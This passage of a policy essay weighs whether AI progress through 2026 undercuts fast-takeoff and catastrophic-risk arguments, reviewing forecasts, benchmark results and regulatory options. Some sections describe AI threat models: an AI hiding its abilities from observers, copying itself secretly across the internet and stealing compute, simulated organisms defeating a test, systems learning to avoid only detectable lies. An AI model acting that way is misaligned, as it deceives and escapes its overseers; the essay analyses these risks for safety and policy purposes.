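The two sides also disagreed about whether a very uncertain risk can justify restricting what companies build. Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk was zero. The AI Futures Project compared this to early 2020, when some people dismissed the threat of a COVID-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions. It argued that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it is safe. That is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor did propose responding to the risk, with research and early warning systems.

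The two camps largely agreed on milder measures, and the AI Futures Project described its opponents as "maybe 75% allies". In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their forecasts were far apart. The three *AI 2027* participants gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can match the best humans at virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet both camps wanted to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. Both also wanted independent auditors to test models during and after training, as well as stronger protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government.

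Narayanan and Kapoor rejected a fast takeoff more thoroughly than Sacks did, but they still supported frontier regulation, including the kind of outside audits that a California committee wanted to add to SB 53. This is good evidence against the last step of the slowdown argument. Forecasts matter more for strict measures such as licensing, but they aren't decisive there either. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing such an unusual technology can't risk slowing down its own defences.

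The table compares what some of these people and organisations expected from AI with the policies they preferred.

| Who | Expected pace | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Superintelligence very far off | No state-by-state rules |
| OpenAI | Takeoff already under way, according to Altman | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| Marcus | AGI by 2027 unlikely; new methods needed | Laws on present harms; research beyond scaling |
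| Said Kaymakci | A plateau, but AGI possible | Audits; a federal board able to pause or recall AI systems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects spread over decades | Resilience, transparency and audits; no licensing |
| AI Futures Project | Self-improvement within two to ten years | Transparency and audits; more open to limits on AI companies |

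## Did AI safety advocates predict what they were said to have predicted?

Sacks described a prediction in which one model improves itself, outpaces its rivals and soon becomes superintelligent, but he did not name anyone who had made it. Some well-known advocates of AI safety expected something close to this. Others had argued against it for years, and the most detailed forecast of a fast takeoff put it in 2027.

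### Writers who expected a sudden takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether the first project to reach takeoff would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world, and he thought the answer depended mainly on the takeoff's speed. If it lasted days or weeks, the first project would probably finish alone, because a rival could keep up only if it were at almost the same stage. If it lasted decades, several projects could go through it together. Bostrom considered a takeoff of decades unlikely, so Sacks's description fits much of the book, but it doesn't fit Bostrom's view of when human-level AI would arrive. He cited surveys in which AI experts gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075, and he thought they were too confident that it would arrive by then.

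Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for an even more abrupt change. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with another safety researcher, he described one way it could happen. A company uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs. The next version works on itself, and the results are so good that the company gives it ten times the computing power. The resulting AI is general enough to realise that people are watching, so it hides its abilities. It then builds a secret copy elsewhere on the internet, steals more computing power and continues until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possible path and that his view did not depend on its details.

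The sketch includes the self-improvement and speed that Sacks described, but Yudkowsky expected very little warning. His main prediction was that the economy would keep growing by about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On this view, nobody should expect to see one company pulling further ahead, and an AI that was hiding its abilities would not top the benchmark tables. Yudkowsky and someone who thinks AI is harmless would both have predicted an ordinary 2025, so an ordinary 2025 cannot settle which of them is right. GPT-5 is therefore not evidence against his theory, but very little that anyone could observe before the catastrophe would support it either.

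### The case for a slower takeoff

Yudkowsky's opponent in that debate, Paul Christiano, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and also took the danger seriously. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely. He reasoned that a slightly worse AGI is easier to build than a real one, so someone will build it first, and it would already transform the economy and military power almost as much. The change would therefore build up over years and across many groups, rather than come from a single breakthrough by a small group.

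Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even in his slow takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

Yudkowsky attacked the claim that an almost-AGI would have almost the same effect as an AGI. He argued that chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He also argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, broke the trend in playing strength while adding little to existing AI techniques. Christiano had already responded to the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at technology, whereas companies try to make AI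 useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this only showed AI might develop differently from brains. He added that regulation and bureaucracy could keep weaker AI from changing the economy much before far stronger AI arrived.

Neither man has been proved right, because no such doubling of world output has begun. But the steady improvement and close competition of 2025 are roughly what Christiano's argument implies for the years before a takeoff. If GPT-5 was evidence in this debate, it favoured Christiano's side, and both sides were worried about AI.

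Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that "lots of people in the AI safety community" strongly disagreed with him, so Sacks had not invented the view he was attacking. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Some forecasts fall between the two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, compared this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

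### What *AI 2027* said about 2025

Alexander later helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the forecast that critics of AI safety most often had in mind in 2025. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, month by month. It came out in April, four months before GPT-5, and included enough numbers for others to check it.

AI 2027 titles its section on mid-2025 "Stumbling Agents". Companies advertise AI agents that can order food or update a budget, but few people use them. Coding agents begin to change programmers' work, though they are expensive and unreliable, and people online share stories of agents' funniest mistakes. The week of jokes about GPT-5's arithmetic in August 2025 was consistent with this scenario.

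AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a self-assessment. The table combines its results with a figure for one benchmark from a comment quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*.

| Subject | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI personal assistants, mid-2025 | On sale but not widely used | Much as forecast |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
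| OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, mid-2025 | 65% | About 60% in early August |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's margin over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the group estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, though the figure depends on how the predictions are combined. A simple average gives 75%. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, predicting a score of 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%.

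The scenario's takeoff comes much later. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can replace its best programmers, and in December it has a superintelligence, which is a fast takeoff by any usual definition. Recursive self-improvement drives it. AI makes OpenBrain's work on better algorithms 50% faster in early 2026, ten times as fast by June 2027, and about fifty times as fast by September. AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026, and warns that its forecasts are much more uncertain after that. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project wrote that there were "no discontinuities in our model", only growth that became very fast.

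Even the year was less firm than the title suggested. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told an interviewer in May 2025 that he now thought 2028 was more likely (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). In November the authors added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The distinction is valid, because a forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think the event will probably come later. But the authors should have expected readers to take a year in the title as the prediction.

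The scenario forecast too large a lead for the top company, as Sacks would have expected. By early 2026 the top American companies were so close that it was hard to say which one led. But rivals do not fall hopelessly behind in the scenario. In early 2026 several competitors, including one with an open-weight model, match the best AI that OpenBrain has released, and OpenBrain responds with a better one. In August 2027 the leading Chinese company is only two months behind, partly because China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models.

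Those two months matter because, in the scenario, AI has by then made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster, so two months of work is worth about four years at the old pace. AI 2027 could therefore be wrong about the margin in 2025 and still be right that a small one would become decisive later. Its scenario requires a leader, but not a large lead before takeoff.

### Forecasts that failed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has often warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, made the clearest failed prediction. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. By September, when the six months ended, AI was probably writing less than half of the world's code, and a smaller share of the code that companies put into use.

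Much of Amodei's error was about adoption. Even if a model could have written 90% of code that summer, his prediction would have come true only if programmers everywhere had changed how they worked within a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of delay. The models of March 2025 weren't good enough either. Amodei's prediction was also far more aggressive than the one in *AI 2027*, which critics treated as extreme. *AI 2027* did not have AI take over programming at its leading company until March 2027.

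The missed prediction is a good reason to discount his dates, but he had not predicted a takeoff by September 2025, so it does not show that his warnings about catastrophe were wrong. Sacks and Krishnan could fairly cite it as an example of the hype they complained about, though the attack on "doomers" is weaker when the person who exaggerated was also selling the product.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a mistake about open-source models that bears more directly on Sacks's argument. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that open-source models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions against evidence from mid-2026. Three were on track, four were still open or too early to judge, and only the one about open-source models, which Sacks had expected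 to play a large role, had clearly failed.

### Forecasts that move

None of the writers discussed here predicted a takeoff by August 2025, so its absence then could not refute their forecasts. This is especially true of *AI 2027*, which described a mildly disappointing 2025 as part of a scenario that ended in superintelligence.

People should stop listening to a forecaster who keeps postponing the predicted event, and Kokotajlo's dates did slip like this for a while. In May 2025 he thought the events of the scenario would come in about 2028. By February 2026 his median date for the full automation of coding, which is only the start of the takeoff, was 2029. He therefore expected the takeoff to be no closer than he had nine months earlier.

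The group later moved its forecast dates earlier. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, companies would have an "automated coder" by the middle of 2027, meaning an AI they would rather keep than their human programmers. The group also admitted that some of its predictions had been wrong. China had not merged its AI companies into one national project, and survey results on how much the public cared about AI had barely changed.

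A forecaster who revises his dates can still be worth listening to if he predicts what should happen in the meantime, and the same update included a simple model that does this. It takes how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in the spring of 2028. If the gain stops doubling before then, it will be clear that the model was wrong.

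This model's weakness is its starting value for how much AI speeds up programmers, which nobody knows. The nonprofit METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in one study, but thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about four times, though they may have overrated their company's product. With the other assumptions unchanged, starting from 1.04 moves the date to 2030, and starting from four brings it forward to autumn 2027.

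The group also decided that its future forecasts would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes the forecasts clearer, but if a government restricts AI and no takeoff follows, the forecasters can say they were not wrong because the condition was not met.

Sacks's own prediction that nothing dramatic will happen is also hard to test without a date.

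### What later evidence showed

By the autumn of 2026 there was enough evidence to judge forecasts of the general pace of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by less than their reputation suggests. Todd thought that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

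The largest surprises were in mathematics. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

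Todd had a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also scored his own predictions, and reported that he had underestimated progress in mathematics and coding and probably overestimated revenue. He noted that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AI progress in 2025 was slower than people had expected. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, since AI can beat forecasts on benchmarks for years without improving itself. Todd's conclusion is also compatible with the AI Futures Project's grades. AI advanced more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted but faster than almost everyone else had, so Todd counted the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest company would have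 annualised revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published evidence about self-improvement itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude was doing. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work entirely on its own.

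IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to grade that model's work, and it had a reason to want the number noticed, because Amodei was calling for AI developers to slow down together. An outside evaluator might have arrived at quite a different percentage, although a constant bias in the ratings could not easily explain the steep rise since February.

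The figure does not measure how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, or lower, if the company had to wait for computing power to run its experiments. Still, AI doing AI research is the mechanism Sacks called a "sleight of hand". Within a year of GPT-5, a leading company was using a large part of it, though people were still in charge, as he had said they would be.

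### Whom the charge fits

Sacks's charge is fair only if someone predicted that one company would be visibly pulling away by 2025. *AI 2027* comes closest, because it wrongly predicted a lead of several months. But its predicted takeoff was still more than a year away, and the rest of its account of 2025 held up reasonably well.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom believed in the kind of takeoff Sacks described, but they did not say it would be under way by 2025. Yudkowsky's theory had therefore not been tested, and Sacks was wrong to say it had failed. He could fairly have said that it was hard to test. His charge does not fit Christiano at all, who had spent years arguing that progress would look much as it did in 2025.

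## Does catastrophic risk depend on a fast takeoff?

If Sacks was right and there will never be a fast takeoff, how much that reduces catastrophic risk depends on how dangerous a slow takeoff would be. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a one-third chance. Suppose, for illustration, that someone with the same estimate puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow, or about 13% overall. On learning that takeoff would certainly be slow, this person should lower the overall figure to 10%. It would fall to zero only if a slow takeoff carried no risk.

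People also mean different things by a fast takeoff. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) separated five ideas that often get mixed up. Progress might take little time, even if it follows an existing trend. It might be discontinuous, meaning much faster than past trends suggested. It might be concentrated, leaving one group with far more powerful AI than anyone else. AI might speed up AI research so much that growth becomes explosive, or one particular system might keep improving itself. Sacks's evidence about companies overtaking one another is mostly about concentration. Carlsmith thought all five could be important, but that serious risks could arise without any of them.

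### Misuse

To cause a disaster with AI, a criminal or hostile government needs a model that is good at one dangerous task and a target with weak defences. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent, or even as capable as a person in most ways. The risk also doesn't depend on one company being ahead, because an attacker has more models to choose from when several companies have equally capable ones.

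By 2026, AI posed a practical problem in cybersecurity. Frontier models had become much better at finding software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. The federal government responded to the abilities of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. There had been no takeoff, although AI may have sped up the improvement by doing some of the research at companies such as Anthropic.

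Even Kapoor and Narayanan, in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wrote that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance" in cyberattacks. They thought schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They were still hopeful because of the precedent of fuzzers, programs that test software automatically and have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download fuzzers, but they became mainly a tool for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

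The history of the transition is less comforting. When malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers had the upper hand for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A large software company can afford to repair the flaws that AI finds, but a small hospital may not be able to. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) warned that damaging AI incidents may become "a persistent feature of the environment". He argued that AI's value to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. This remaining benefit is a better measure of success than market share, which Krishnan proposed.

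Even a very damaging cyberattack would fall far short of human extinction. But an attack on hospitals or a power grid could plausibly cause "critical harm" as New York's legislature defined it in the RAISE Act.

Biological attacks involve more steps. AI may make information easier to find, but an attacker still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to concentrate on those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology products, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. In their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that bioterrorism was no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons was already online. That comparison holds if AI only looks things up, but not if it can also work out why an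 experiment went wrong, which a website can't do. Models could gain that ability through gradual improvement.

### Loss of control during gradual progress

Carlsmith was mainly concerned with AI that people can no longer control. He argued that by 2070 it may be possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works in the real world and outperforms the best people at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to build it. But making it reliably safe would be much harder than making a version that looks safe enough to use. Some of these systems would seek power in ways nobody intended, because power helps with almost any goal. If people failed to stop them, the systems could end up permanently in charge.

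In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that every step in his argument for an AI catastrophe would happen by 2070, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. None of the steps requires fast progress or one AI to pull ahead. He noted that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. He chose 2070 so that many readers would live to see whether he was right, and wrote that the main arguments didn't depend on a particular date.

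Carlsmith used a thought experiment to answer the objection that nobody would use an AI that might turn on them. In it, scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people, and the chimpanzees design vaccines, cancer cures and winning election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. It would be hard to resist using them during a pandemic, or while a rival country was using its own, even if everyone knew that they would seize power given the chance.

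Testing might not reveal the problem either. Carlsmith cited an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria studied simulated organisms that evolve. Ofria wanted to limit how fast they copied themselves, so he measured each mutant's speed in an isolated test and deleted any that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test and start again afterwards. These very simple programs defeated the test without a sudden leap in ability.

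*What failure looks like* describes how people might gradually lose control of AI (Christiano, 2019). In the first part of the story, people hand more and more work to AI that is very good at meeting measurable targets, which are only stand-ins for what people want. For example, an AI that helps the police reduce complaints and make people feel safe may eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

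The second part describes how a slow takeoff could end in a sudden collapse. Training also produces some systems that seek influence, and they behave well because that is the best way to get more work. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a series of failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate.

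Christiano called a fast takeoff "a key risk factor" but wrote, "I'm scared even if we have several years." His catastrophe scenario fits a slow takeoff better, because people need time to put AI to work throughout the economy. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared this to delegating work to 100 billion employees. Once people had delegated the work, they could not easily take it back, because the system they had created would be powerful enough to stop them.

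### Many systems and no leader

A catastrophe might also come from competition among many AI systems, none of which is in charge. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined software that does managers' jobs. Nearly all companies adopt it because those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as mining, construction and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without people. They sell goods so cheaply that regulators struggle to prove any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against humanity's interests, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

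Critch told three versions of the story. In one, AI replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in the third banks automate to keep up. All three end the same way because competition drives them. He compared this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who keep going even if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. Making one company's AI safe would therefore not be enough. Critch thought this was true of both slow and fast takeoffs.

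Sacks's argument does least to rule out this route to catastrophe, because the route needs several evenly matched competitors. But it also requires owners to lose control of their companies. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, they could tell it to stop long before the water ran out. Critch assumed that training would leave the companies with goals nobody fully understood, and that governments could not shut them down without something like a civil war. The second assumption is more doubtful, since governments would have years to act before the companies became that strong.

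A more immediate problem is that many AI systems may share the same faults. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warned that one unusual situation could cause every similar AI agent to fail in the same way. Someone monitoring the agents would see them all confidently agree and might conclude that they were working properly. This weakens the hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check.

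### The slow loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described the most gradual route to catastrophe, which involves no AI plot and no collapse. They argued that institutions serve people fairly well mainly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people have some influence even in a dictatorship, because soldiers can refuse orders.

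If AI did nearly all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues pointed to countries that live off oil, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Sharing out the profits from AI would replace people's wages, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems can put these to more profitable use.

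This route could take decades, but it needs AI that can replace people at almost everything, and it needs people to let that happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argued that they would not. He said such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Workers have resisted new technology before, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also thought the outcome would differ between countries. The European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States and might absorb the shock more easily.

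Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated some of this, suggesting that a government with AI surveillance and automated weapons could stop unrest before it became a threat. But the government would need those tools before the public organised, so a slower takeoff would improve the public's chances. Jedlička is right that a peaceful slide into powerlessness is unlikely. His forecast isn't reassuring, though, because he expected conflict over AI to become a major source of disruption, possibly before very advanced AI existed.

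### What each route needs

The table compares these routes with the sudden takeover that Sacks had in mind.

| Route to catastrophe | Needs a fast takeoff? | Needs a single leader? | Needs AGI within a few years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one AI | Yes | Yes | No, it could happen at any date |
| Biological or cyber misuse | No | No | No, one dangerous skill is enough |
| Loss of control over misaligned AI | No, but speed makes it worse | No | No, but the AI must eventually be very capable |
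| Many competing systems | No | No, it needs several competitors | No, but AI must eventually be able to run companies |
| Slow loss of human influence | No | No | No, but AI must eventually replace most human work |

A route that needs few conditions may still be unlikely, but the last column helps show which risks are urgent. If AGI is 50 years away, legislators can leave the production web to their successors, but they need to address cyberattacks now.

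### What slow progress gives people time to do

The best defence of the slowdown argument is that slow progress makes all these routes easier to block, even if it doesn't close them. Carlsmith quoted the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Developers would then be unlikely to keep building systems that failed in alarming ways, and they would have time to find solutions.

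Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paper clips, they argued, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treated AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, on which developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's insides.

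Societies have also held back from dangerous technologies before. Carlsmith, who argued for the other side, acknowledged that countries such as the United States built less nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that people have mostly refused, for ethical reasons, to clone humans. He thought corrections like these "could well be enough to avert catastrophe".

Timothy B. Lee rejected both the sudden and the gradual scenarios in his 2024 Understanding AI article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. He expected people to leave short-term decisions to AI and keep the important ones, just as a self-driving taxi decides how to get around a parked car but the passenger chooses the destination. Some readers objected that a company or army with a person in charge would lose to one without. Lee replied that strategic decisions rarely have to be quick and often involve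 choosing between values. Another reader agreed with Lee, arguing that a thousand robots would hardly be worse off with a human commander who only told them which hill to attack. That is persuasive if the commander can judge which hill matters, but if only the AI can, the commander has no real control.

Ordinary law may also handle many gradual harms. Narayanan and Kapoor compared cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, the cause is usually clear and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Social media's harms are much harder to trace, researchers still disagree about them, and regulators have been slow to act. A company whose AI agent steals money is in roughly the same position as the car maker, so existing law should work fairly well. The slow loss of human influence is more like social media. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*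 (2025) describes this loss as having no single defining event, so there may never be an obvious moment for a court or regulator to step in.

Slow progress is therefore an advantage, but Carlsmith gave good reasons not to rely on it. Developers may notice a problem without being able to solve it. If they punish an AI for lying, for example, it may learn only to avoid lies that they can detect. More capable systems may also produce fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people will catch. And some developers may carry on despite the warnings, which pressures their competitors to do the same. Carlsmith compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. Christiano added that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a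 medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

### Which policies depend on speed

The case for the most drastic measures, such as halting development, depends most on a fast takeoff. If AI could go from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, a government that waited for clear evidence would act too late, so it might have to halt development while AI still seemed safe. If the same change took ten years, the government could wait for more evidence and halt development later. Some people would still support a halt because they think that nobody will solve the technical problem of making AI safe, or that companies will be too powerful to stop by then. But they would have to defend those claims instead of relying on the lack of time.

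| Policy | Main reason for it | If takeoff will be slow |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate halt to development | AI could become uncontrollable before anyone can react | Loses much of its support |
| Licenses that limit powerful AI to a few developers | Governments can watch a few companies more closely | Loses some support, though misuse is still a reason |
| Testing before release | It can reveal dangerous abilities and give defenders time | Keeps its support |
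| Safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Governments learn what is going wrong | Keeps its support and may be more useful |
| Better cyber defences and screening of biological orders | They make attacks harder, with or without AI | Keeps its support |
| Human oversight of major decisions and taxes on AI revenue | They help people keep some influence | May gain support |

Licensing is the hardest to judge. Someone who fears a sudden takeover may want only a handful of companies to have powerful AI, so that the government can monitor them. Without that fear, the case for licensing depends more on preventing misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that widely available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, keeping the best models from the public would delay attackers only briefly, unless the government also restricted open-weight models. That delay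 could still help a hospital that used it to repair its systems.

The measures in the last row mostly apply to the companies and agencies that use AI, so they fall largely outside frontier regulation. Kulveit and colleagues thought they would mainly be stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI alone may lose power to countries that don't. They also wrote that nobody yet had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a weak argument for a bill like SB 53, even though it doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

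The case for relying on slow progress depends on incident reporting, because Garfinkel's argument works only if people notice when AI goes wrong. The first people to notice will often be employees of the company that built it, and the company may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Reporting rules like those in SB 53 make it harder for companies to do so.

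## Do closely matched AI companies remove the case for rules against concentrated power?

Sacks most feared a single AI company allied with the state, and he was reassured that several companies had similar models. Axios took his post to mean that the fear of one model dominating everything now looked far-fetched. On this view, competition already keeps power spread out, and regulation would concentrate it by driving out small companies or giving officials control over the large ones. The argument works only if the companies remain closely matched once AI becomes powerful enough to matter, and if their competition protects people who don't own an AI company.

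### How close the companies are

There is strong evidence of convergence, meaning that several companies' best models perform about equally well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 and Google's scored 1,117. The top four models were about 97 points apart in the previous year's report and fewer than 25 apart by March 2026, when Anthropic had 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481.

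As in chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side will win. OpenAI's lead over Google in early 2023 meant that voters would prefer its answer about 76% of the time. With a 97-point gap the figure is 64%, and with the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI it is 53%.

Arena may exaggerate how close the models are. If most voters ask questions that every leading model answers well, being much better at scientific research will do little to raise a model's rating. Stanford HAI also describes a study that found that training on more Arena data improves scores on similar tests, so a high rating may partly reflect that training.

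Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, avoids some of these problems and shows a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, the best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in late 2025 scored between 152 and 155. By October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. In November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

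Models also still had different strengths. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 professional tasks, but also judged it bad at software engineering. Sacks's August 2025 claims about similar scores, leapfrogging and specialisation were therefore still largely true 15 months later.

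But the companies converged while improving quickly. GPT-5.2 ranked second among the models Epoch AI tracked when OpenAI released it in December 2025. Within a year it had fallen to a tie for 44th, and the best score had risen to 173. Meta, which Sacks had praised for its open models, did not keep up and made little progress on Arena after early 2025.

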